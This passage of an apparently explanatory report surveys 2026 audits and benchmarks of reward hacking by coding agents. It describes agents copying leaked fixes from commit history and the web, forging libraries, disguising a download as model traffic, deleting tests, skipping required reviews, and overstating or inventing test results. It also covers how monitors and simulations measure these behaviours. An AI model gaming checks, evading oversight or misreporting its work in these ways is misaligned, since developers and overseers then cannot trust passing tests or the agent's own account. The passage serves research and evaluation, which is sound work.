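GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI and Anthropic models in the top seven places. Some of these models are among the most capable, so the link between capability and cheating reported in *Chasing the Public Score* has exceptions.

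GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate is 72% on CheatBench, and GPT-6.2 Sol's is 1.1% here. Both the model and the benchmark changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference, or whether OpenAI nearly eliminated cheating between the two versions. Versions can differ greatly. For example, Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%, about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

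Three of these published rates are for model versions that CheatBench also tested. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate on both benchmarks. Grok 4.7 cheats slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash on CheatBench (78% against 75%) but less on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three models are too few for a useful rank correlation, since two random rankings of three models would agree on the lowest a third of the time. Still, Opus 5.5's rate is far below the other two on both benchmarks, and it did not cheat on any of CheatBench's repository issues.

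### One model on several benchmarks

Researchers have tested GPT-5, now an old model, on both contest problems and edits to existing repositories, using a different definition of cheating for each.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as cheating | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Contest problems with fair tests | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | 0.7% |
| ImpossibleBench | Contest problems with one wrong test | Passing the tests | 2.9% |
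| ImpossibleBench | Repository edits with one wrong test | Passing the tests | 76% |
| CheatBench | Repository issues | Seeking or using an existing fix, or tampering | 0% |

The highest and lowest rates both come from edits to existing code. GPT-5 had to cheat to pass ImpossibleBench, but on CheatBench it could fix the issue honestly and did not look for the published solution. The ImpossibleBench result is more relevant to a team that expects its agent to meet many outdated tests, and the CheatBench result is more relevant to a team worried about copied fixes.

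Claude Mythos Preview's rate varies similarly. It attempted to cheat in 7.8% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), compared with 37.5% on Anthropic's impossible coding problems without extra instructions. The institute's rate is much lower even though its definition of cheating is broader than Anthropic's and includes any action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited.

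## Audits of agents fixing bugs in real repositories

SWE-bench tasks are issues that developers have already resolved, so an agent can sometimes retrieve the existing fix instead of working one out. Most from-scratch tasks lack this shortcut because nobody has published a program that matches the specification. ProgramBench is an exception, since it asks for copies of well-known open-source programs. Several audits in 2026 measured how often agents retrieve existing fixes and found rates from almost zero to well over half of all runs.

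### Where agents find existing fixes

A repository stores each change to a project as a commit. To build a task, benchmark developers copy a repository and rewind its files to the commit just before the fix. Rewinding does not delete the later commits, so unless the developers remove them, an agent can find the fix by searching the history.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe benchmark hacking by a model that their company, Poolside, was training. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The model was finding the fixes in the repositories' history. After the team removed the later commits, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. With GitHub blocked, they searched web archives, other code hosts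 and package registries, where later releases of a project contain the fix. Some of these searches failed.

A model may also remember a fix from its training data, and no restriction on the environment can prevent that. An agent can also learn from the environment that a fix exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the data tool jq using the installed copy, which was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and was more inclined to search for the solution.

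### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

The jq case comes from a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, in which a model read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditing model saw the task and the agent's steps, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the repository's history.

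Cursor then reran the benchmark in a strict environment that hid the history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark of 300 past issues in nine programming languages.

| Model | Pro, standard | Pro, strict | Drop on Pro (points) | Drop on Multilingual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 9.1 |
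| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 | under 1 |

The 63% figure and the 14-point drop measure different things. If 63% of successes used a retrieved fix, retrieval played a part in about 55% of all runs. If Opus 4.8 could not have solved any of those tasks without retrieval, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so the model could probably have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it looked up the fix by itself.

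Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Composer, which competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it prefers its own private benchmark to public ones. But Composer had the largest drop on Pro, and Jain says Cursor therefore does not treat Composer's standard score as reliable. He gives no error rate for the auditing model, but the drops in score do not depend on its judgment. The drops could slightly overstate how much agents gained from retrieved fixes, because the strict environment also blocked online documentation.

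The rate also depends on how Cursor ran the model. The model tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 dropped 4 to 5 points at the low, medium and high effort settings, but 8 to 9 points at the two highest settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 dropped 1 to 4 points. A team that uses Opus 4.8 at an ordinary setting should not expect the audit's 63%, even on old public bugs.

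### A different result for Claude Opus 4.6

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran a narrower experiment in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026). They compared the public SWE-Bench Pro environments with copies from which they had removed all later commits. The agent had no internet access in either condition, and most models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% in the public environments and 50.58% in the copies.

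This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's result for the same model, Opus 4.6, which lost less than one point when Cursor blocked access to both the history and the web. The most likely reason is that the two teams used different scaffolds and prompts, which affect whether an agent reads the history. Gupta and colleagues used their own scaffold, with a prompt that suggests exploring the repository first.

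Their experiment with Alibaba's Qwen models shows how much the prompt can affect scores. With the usual prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% in the public environments and 49.7% in the cleaned ones. When the prompt told the agent to read the history before editing any file, its score in the public environments rose to 66.8%, about 17 points above the cleaned score. The instruction did not mention looking for a fix, and many developers would consider it good advice. It would be harmless in an ordinary repository.

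Chance could explain part of the disagreement over Opus 4.6. The margin of error for the Amazon team's difference is about 2.3 points if all the runs are independent. If Cursor ran each task once, its margin could be as large as five points.

The Amazon team also counted solved tasks in which the agent had displayed the exact commit containing the fix. This happened on 4.7% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum rates, because an agent can also learn the fix from a nearby commit or a later release. Most of the other models almost never displayed the commit, and their scores hardly changed after the cleaning. Qwen3-Coder Next had the largest drop, about 14 points. How much an agent benefits from a leaked fix therefore depends on its behavior as well as on the benchmark.

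### Cleaned versions of SWE-Bench Pro

Two teams have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro. In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released the version described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They removed the later commits, and during a run the agent can connect only to the model that powers it. A program then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the repository and tests them there.

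The team blocked internet access after finding that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of these, so it had needed the copied fix for about a third of them, close to the quarter implied by Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8. The other repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocks code hosts and corrects 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 171 tasks, or about 23% of the original benchmark.

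Claude Opus 5, a newer model, copied much less than Opus 4.8. With internet access, it contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25, while Opus 4.8 found a fix on the web in 57% of runs. The scaffolds and tasks differ, so the gap may not be due entirely to the model.

Some agents still cheated when retrieval was blocked. When they could not download a library that their change needed, they made a fake version of it outside the files they were supposed to submit. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a library. Their changes passed in the environment where the agent had worked but failed in the fresh copy. Gemini also tried to disguise a download request as traffic to its own model. An agent could forge a library just as easily while writing a new feature in a company's private code, where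 there is no existing fix to copy.

On the cleaned benchmark, Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. The team points out that the fixes are older than the models, so Opus 5 may have solved some tasks from memory.

### Weak tests

Agents can also pass a repository benchmark with incorrect code when the tests check too little. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes passes caused by poor test design from passes an agent gets by actively exploiting leaked information. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team discarded 33 tasks mainly because their tests were insufficient. One task asked for a cache, which stores data for quick retrieval. Its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

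Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated how common such tasks are by having Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass the tests, then running them. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, about 28.5%. The first round succeeded on nine tasks, and two further rounds, in which the model used information about its earlier failures, added five. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve repositories, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

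This percentage is the share of tasks with a loophole, whereas a cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent uses one. Rajan's attacker set out to write bad code and could try again after failing, while an agent in SWE-bench is trying to fix the bug and can't see the grading tests. If the agent wrote a wrong patch on 20% of the weakly tested tasks and the tests missed half of those patches, wrong patches would pass on about 3% of all tasks (0.285 × 0.2 × 0.5), and many of them would be honest mistakes.

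Rajan acknowledges that the audit does not show whether a deployed model would write such patches, and looks for evidence in the results of 134 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. Among tasks that developers had rated equally difficult, the models passed the flagged ones 14.14 percentage points more often on average. Rajan takes this as a sign that models do produce wrong patches that pass.

The flagged tasks may be easier in ways the ratings miss. Every entry was tested on the same 14 flagged tasks and 35 others, so a chance difference between these two small groups would show up in nearly all 134 results. The reported margin of error, about 2.3 points, does not account for this. Maintainers' reviews of passing patches show more directly how many are wrong.

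### Tasks with no fix to copy

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on what agents do when there is no published fix to copy. The NVIDIA researchers ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks in 91 repositories. Both benchmarks involve changes to existing code, but only SWE-bench Multilingual consists of past issues with published fixes.

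Three language models judged each run by majority vote. They looked for attempts to get the solution from the web, later commits or other files on the machine. They also counted code that the agent wrote from memory of the original project. The table gives the results, as percentages of all runs, when agents had internet access and had not been told to avoid shortcuts.

| Model | Attempts, past issues | Attempts, original tasks | Solved with a shortcut, past issues | Solved with a shortcut, original tasks |
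|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% | 89.1% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1% | 74.6% | 72.1% | 3.8% |

The agents searched for solutions in most runs on both benchmarks, but on the original tasks they seldom found anything that helped them pass. Part of the difference is that the original tasks are harder and the models solved fewer of them. Among solved tasks, shortcuts helped with 44% to 80% of the past issues and 5% to 17% of the original tasks. The ranking of the models also changed, with DeepSeek attempting shortcuts least often on past issues and most often on original tasks.

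The rate at which agents retrieve existing fixes for old public bugs therefore may not carry over even to other edits of existing code. For most work in a private repository, the share of tasks with a fix to copy, and thus the share solved by copying, should be close to zero. Exceptions include bugs in open-source components that the company uses and problems that a colleague has already fixed in another version of the product. In those cases the team would often want the agent to reuse the fix.

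Agents can keep searching for an existing fix even when there is none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from a private collection. The tasks are set in three large open-source projects, Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code but not change it. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed the later commits, so they could not reach any existing fix.

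Nearly all the models looked for one anyway. They typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. They searched the history first, then the version-control system's internal storage, and finally the rest of the machine. No model searched on two of the simpler tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. Gui believes models pick up this habit in training environments that leak answers, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

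Gui lists which kinds of search occurred at least once in three runs, so the results cannot be converted into a rate per run. They also leave out behavior that other audits count, because Gui's definition treats browsing the history with a routine command and reproducing a fix from memory as honest work.

Claude Opus 4.8 made only one recorded search, a query about installed packages on a task where Gui considers that ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones, but Cursor's audit found Opus 4.8 looking up fixes in more than half of its runs. The blocked internet connection does not fully explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts to go online. The prompt, the effort setting or the ban on editing files may have mattered more.

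Failed searches would not affect the code that a team receives, but an agent that searches a developer's whole disk could read personal files, other projects and passwords.

### Instructions and training against retrieval

Ludwig and colleagues found that a clear instruction reduced retrieval attempts far more than cutting off the internet, which on its own left them almost unchanged. They told agents to build their own solution from the repository they were given, without using the original project's later code, remembered fixes or files stored elsewhere. On past issues, the share of runs with a retrieval attempt fell from 61–90% to 10–14%, even with the internet available. On the original tasks, it fell to 3–8%.

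With the instruction, the models solved 73% to 77% of the past issues, compared with 81% to 90% without it. Their scores were about the same when the researchers cut off the internet instead. On the original tasks, the instruction did not consistently raise or lower scores. The attempt rates rely on the judges, who agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of the runs checked, all of which were Qwen's runs on past issues.

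Adams and colleagues had less success with a one-sentence ban. When they tried it on a version of Poolside's model that was especially prone to copying, the model copied less often but did not stop. Technical blocks can also fail. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agents tried other commands when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions.

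The Qwen Team also added a penalty to the model's training. A monitor read each run, and the model lost reward if it had searched for the original fix or used a similar shortcut. The table shows the share of runs the monitor flagged after training with and without the penalty.

| Benchmark | Flagged without the penalty | Flagged with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.5% | 2.1% |
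| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.2% | 1.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30.6% | 0.2% |

The share of tasks that the model solved without being flagged rose from 40% to 61% on average. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the model may also have learned shortcuts the monitor does not recognize. The team tried to prevent this by regularly reviewing runs and adding new patterns to the monitor.

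An earlier review of the model's training runs suggests why retrieval is worth penalizing separately. The tasks came from real GitHub changes, and the team had already removed later commits. The agent retrieved a solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. In 30% of runs, the agent fitted its code too closely to the visible tests, and only 52% of those runs passed. Such overfitting is closer to the behavior that SpecBench was built to detect, and it did not depend on a published fix. The lower pass rate does not prove that overfitting makes a run less likely to pass, since agents may do this mainly on harder tasks.

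### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Researchers who call retrieval cheating argue that a SWE-bench score is supposed to measure how well an agent can repair code, and that a copied fix is little evidence of how the agent would handle a bug nobody has solved. Ludwig and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as satisfying the benchmark's checks without independently completing the task. Gui defines cheating as seeking information that dates from after the task's starting point or that contains the answer.

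The opposing argument is that good engineers look things up. A developer who finds a bug in an open-source library would normally check whether somebody has already fixed it, and could waste a day by not checking. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability, and they did not want to discourage agents from reading other projects' source code on GitHub. They describe a borderline case in which an agent that had to write an image-rendering program found a similar program on its author's website. The task was inspired by that program but did not copy it directly, and the team was unwilling to dismiss the agent's search as cheating. Jain likewise says that some evaluations should leave the internet and the history open, because using them well is part of the work.

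Much of the disagreement comes from tasks that do not say what is allowed. The standard prompt in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment neither permitted nor prohibited looking for a solution. Attempts fell sharply once the prompt prohibited it, which suggests that in most runs the agent was not determined to break a rule. Agents still tried in 10% to 14% of runs after the prohibition, and those attempts are better evidence of cheating, as are Gemini's disguised request and the forged libraries.

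For a team's own work, the benchmark's purpose matters less than whether the agent discloses what it did. A published fix may be the best solution available, but it may also have been written for a different version of the software or carry a license the company can't accept. A developer can check the version and the license if the agent names its source.

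## What is observed when people use coding agents on their own code

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the tasks. They can also study ordinary work, where developers use agents for their own tasks in their own repositories. An agent has little reason to suspect that it is being tested there, and the rates describe the setting that a team cares about. But ordinary work comes without held-out tests or a reference solution, so researchers have to infer cheating from transcripts, developers' complaints or the code that a project accepted.

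### Transluce's study of 8,600 sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 sessions. A session is the record of one conversation between a developer and an agent, including the commands the agent ran and their output. About 5,000 sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the research lab's own use of coding agents.

The researchers looked for two behaviors. In the first, which they call monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review, turning off pre-commit checks, deleting a failing test or forging an approval. In the second, overselling, the agent tells the user that the work is more complete, more certain or better tested than the transcript supports.

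Both behaviors overlap with reward hacking, because a developer usually decides whether to accept a change based on tests, reviews and the agent's own account. The overlap is only partial, because the instructions for spotting weakened checks don't list solution retrieval or code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer, which GPT-5 often wrote on ImpossibleBench.

To build the judge, the researchers gave Claude Fable a description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts, had it draft a rubric, and corrected the draft by hand. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases marked as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labeled themselves. After several revisions, they had GPT-5.6 Sol defend the agent as strongly as it could in every severe case and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They reviewed the disagreements and revised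 the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 made the judgments.

The rubric is more lenient about edits to tests than ImpossibleBench is. If an agent corrects a wrong test so that it still catches the errors it should, the judge does not count the edit, though ImpossibleBench would count it as cheating. The rubric is otherwise strict. A bypass counts even if the agent told the user about it or later undid it, and a general instruction such as "just get it done" does not count as permission.

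A case is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. Flagrant cases include those where the agent invented test results or where its reasoning shows it knew its claim was false. Serious consequences include unreviewed code reaching a project's main branch and damage that is hard to undo. The table gives the share of sessions with each behavior.

| Behavior | SWE-chat | Lab's own sessions |
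|---|---|---|
| Weakened checks, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Weakened checks, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overstated success, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overstated success, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The severe rates are more likely too low than too high, because the second model reviewed only severe cases and, under the rubric, the judge chooses the lower severity when in doubt. The totals had no such review and may include more false alarms. Transluce does not report how often the judge agreed with the hand labels.

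The same judge found weakened checks 21 times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, and found overstated success six times as often. Both sets record real work, so there is no single real-world rate for a benchmark to match. Transluce doesn't explain the difference, but its staff may use different models, supervise them more closely or have fewer mandatory checks for an agent to skip.

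### Who and what the rates describe

Severe cases of weakened checks occurred in 1.9% of the 4,990 sessions, or about 95 sessions. One user accounted for 41 of them, and no other user had more than six. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions had unusually explicit code review rules, which gave agents more rules to break. Without this user, about 54 severe cases would remain, or at least 1.1% of the other sessions. A standard margin of error for the 1.9% would be about 0.4 points, but it assumes that sessions are independent, so it greatly understates how much the rate depends on which users contributed.

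Many other sessions contained no check that the agent could have weakened, and counting them lowers the rate. Transluce does not say how many there were. If 40% of SWE-chat sessions had a check, the 14.7% rate across all sessions would mean that agents weakened a check in about 37% of the sessions that had one. A team with compulsory tests and reviews should therefore expect a higher overall rate than a team without them, even if the agent is equally likely to weaken a check when there is one.

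The judge also misses some cases, such as when an agent never starts a required review, because noticing this means checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there. The researchers chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Agents often skipped tests, saying the failures were old or unrelated to their change, but they seldom checked this, and the transcript usually didn't show whether it was true. In other sessions, the user saw the agent bypass a check and gave it more work, which may have been tacit consent.

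Claude Opus 4.6 weakened checks in 16.0% of its SWE-chat sessions and Claude Opus 4.5 in 6.0%, but these figures can't be used to rank models because different people used them for different tasks. Opus 4.6 also accounts for nearly four-fifths of the sessions, so the overall SWE-chat rates mostly describe that model.

### Rates per session and rates per task

The 1.9% figure and GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench's repository edits measure very different things, so the gap between them does not show that cheating almost disappears in practice.

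A benchmark run has one task, but a session with a coding agent can contain many requests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. Command-line sessions had a median of 5 user messages, but about one in twenty had 59 or more. If an agent misbehaved independently in 0.5% of its responses, it would misbehave at least once in 2.5% of sessions with 5 messages and in about 26% of sessions with 59. The rate per session therefore rises with session length, even when the agent's behavior stays the same.

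The severity threshold has the opposite effect. Benchmarks usually count every instance of cheating, however harmless, and an agent in a sandbox can't push unreviewed code to a company's customers. The 14.7% total is more comparable to a benchmark's cheating rate than the 1.9% is, but it includes many behaviors that no coding benchmark counts, such as skipping a review, and excludes some that most benchmarks count, such as hard-coding answers.

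Nobody knows, either, how many SWE-chat sessions contained a contradictory test, as every altered task in ImpossibleBench does.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues counted an episode as a problem only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 selected candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half of them because the conversation did not support them. Two experts then read 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of the 200 genuine.

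Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.3% of the problem episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27.0%, gave an inaccurate account of their own work in 22.6% and wrote faulty code in 17.8%. An episode can belong to several categories. About 3,640 episodes included an inaccurate account, so at most 18% of sessions contained one.

Transluce's judge flagged overstated success in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions, about twice that maximum. The definitions and most of the sessions differ, but a count of objections should be lower anyway, because developers can't object to false claims they don't notice. Complaints are a particularly poor measure of reward hacking, since a hack succeeds when the developer believes the work is sound.

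In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 cases (0.07%). Tang and colleagues attribute the limited damage partly to developers catching mistakes early, since 91.5% of the visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. The 91.5% figure is partly a product of the method, because the data include only episodes in which the developer objected.

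Rates in the study also varied within ordinary use. Developers ran into problems 0.132 times per message when they worked with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 times per message on the command line. Problems also clustered in particular repositories. After a session with a problem, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The developer, the project and the agent often stay the same from one session to the next, and any of them could cause this pattern. The clustering is another reason to distrust margins of error calculated as if sessions were independent.

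Problems per message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Inaccurate accounts from agents made up a growing share of the problems, but that share could have grown without agents giving them more often if faulty code declined faster.

### Changes to tests in merged code

Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java repositories and found that merged pull requests involving agents were less likely than others to change existing tests. Their estimates imply that in a repository where 30% of ordinary pull requests modify existing tests, about 23% to 25% of comparable pull requests involving agents would do so. If agents often got their work accepted by deleting or rewriting inconvenient tests, their merged pull requests should contain more of these edits than other people's.

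Agents mostly added tests. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same repository, those involving agents had 1.65 times the odds of changing test code. If half of a project's ordinary pull requests change tests, this corresponds to about 62% of those involving agents. Across all repositories together, the share of pull requests that changed test code was almost the same with agents (60.1%) as without (59.4%), but projects that use agents heavily may differ from others in how much they test.

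Adding tests could make weak work look good. A new test might check nothing important, or replace the component it should test with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed answers. The study provides some evidence that the agents' tests were not empty. Tests added with an agent's help were more likely to check a result than tests added without one (an odds ratio of 1.71), and when agent-assisted pull requests modified existing tests, they more often added checks. In the 95 repositories the researchers could build, the tests ran about as much of the changed code with agents as without them. The exception was pull requests that changed only tests, where the agents' tests ran 11 percentage points less of the code they were meant to exercise, though this result comes from only 11 repositories.

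The results make it unlikely that widespread deletion of tests is getting past reviewers in these projects, but they reveal little about how often agents try it. Suppose agents tamper with tests in 10% of their pull requests, and reviewers reject 80% of those and 20% of the others. Only 2.7% of the merged pull requests would then contain tampering. Earlier research cited by Milanese and colleagues found that reviewers reject agents' work more often than people's, but nobody has shown that tampering is the reason.

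Developers also remove bad work before anyone opens a pull request. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. If a developer spotted and removed a tampered test during the session, it would not appear in the merged code.

A low rate of test edits can also have causes other than honesty. Shang and colleagues found that agents tend to overlook old tests that still pass but no longer check the right behavior, so agents may be skipping some edits that a careful developer would make. An agent that writes special-case code to pass a test also leaves the test file unchanged. The comparison group probably includes some agents' work, because the researchers could identify agents only by traces such as branch names and co-author lines.

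### OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has directly tested whether the rate of misbehavior measured before a model's release predicts the rate in later use. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues start with real conversations between users and an older model, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next response. Another model then labels the responses for misbehavior. After the release, the researchers label real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

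The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They revised these forecasts after the release because they had improved the simulation, but finalized them before looking at the real outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as about 7 or 15. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Across all the categories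 that changed this much, including deception, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Four categories concern honesty about the model's own work. The table shows the forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.4 and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
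| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| States as fact what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and presents this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast for unfinished work was also close, but assuming no change would have been closer. The simulation beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall by the statistical measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance.

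The worst forecast was for the browser trick, which OpenAI classifies as a form of reward hacking and which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A small difference in the environment can therefore change a cheating rate several times over, even when the requests are real and come from the same kinds of users. A from-scratch benchmark differs from a team's repository far more than the simulation differed from ChatGPT.

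The choice of conversations mattered less. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests than SWE-bench runs did. When asked whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation, GPT-5.2 chose "evaluation" for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and every SWE-bench run. It also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 29% of SWE-bench runs and 0.12% of real conversations. These figures exaggerate how artificial SWE-bench looks as coding work, because the real conversations were ordinary chats. Transcripts of developers fixing bugs would be a fairer comparison.

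### Coding agents inside OpenAI

None of the forecasts above covers coding agents working in repositories. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

Coding sessions are harder to replay because the agent's commands depend on files and services that have since changed, and an unreleased model could do serious damage if it acted on live systems. In a separate experiment, the researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex. A second model simulated the agent's tools. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a judge was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from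 guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time.

Two of the company's system cards report results from this method. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at the second-highest severity level, and no cases at the highest. The company's monitor recognized 97.6% of clearly severe cases in a test on 21 real transcripts, but only 69% of borderline ones.

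The card for GPT-5.6 comes closer to testing a forecast. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The card does not give the two rates side by side. It mentions cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, but the severity level also covers deleting data and getting around security controls, so the rate of severe actions isn't a reward-hacking rate. OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure how the model behaves for outside users. Its employees commonly use the highest reasoning settings, which the company suspects contributed to the increase.

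The rate of severe misbehavior by coding agents in real work is 0.01% in OpenAI's data and 1.9% in SWE-chat, which is 190 times as high. OpenAI judged only the last turn of each session, whereas Transluce judged whole sessions. But a rate of 0.01% per turn would grow only to 0.05% over five independent turns. The rest of the gap must come from the different definitions of "severe" and the different models, judges and users.

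### What observation says about level and cause

Observation can establish how often a defined behavior occurred among a specific group of people, using specific models, over a specific period. Most SWE-chat sessions probably contained no weakened check. Even if the judge caught only half of the cases, about the share that judges caught in ImpossibleBench's repository edits, the true share of sessions with a weakened check would be about 29%. A team whose developers, agents and review rules resemble those in SWE-chat could use such a figure as a rough starting point. It could still be far off, since the same judge found a rate of 0.7% in a different group.

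Observational data can't isolate the effect of editing existing code. Neither Transluce nor Tang and colleagues separate sessions that start a new program from those that change an existing one, and separating them would not be enough because the two kinds of session differ in other ways. A new project usually has fewer tests, fewer automatic checks and no regular reviewers, so agents would weaken fewer checks there even if they were just as likely to cheat in any given situation. Developers may also supervise an agent more closely when it edits software that customers depend on, or give it only the easier tasks.

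Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, as Milanese and colleagues did by comparing changes of similar size within a repository, but the records rarely show why a developer gave one task to an agent and kept another. OpenAI's replays avoid this problem for comparisons between models, because both models respond to the same conversation. To measure the effect of existing code, the same model would need to attempt comparable work in a new program and in an existing one.

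## How to track the gap between task success and end-to-end success

Cheating rates vary so much between settings that a team may learn more by measuring its own agents on its own code. To start, it needs two rates. Task success is the share of changes that pass the tests written for them. End-to-end success is the share that leave the whole system doing what its users need. The team can use the difference between the two rates to judge how far to trust passing tests.

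### Faster parts that did not speed up the whole

The SpecBench team tracked both numbers in an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. The agents started with working versions and could measure how fast their own kernels ran in isolation. The researchers then put each kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but training failed or did not get faster.

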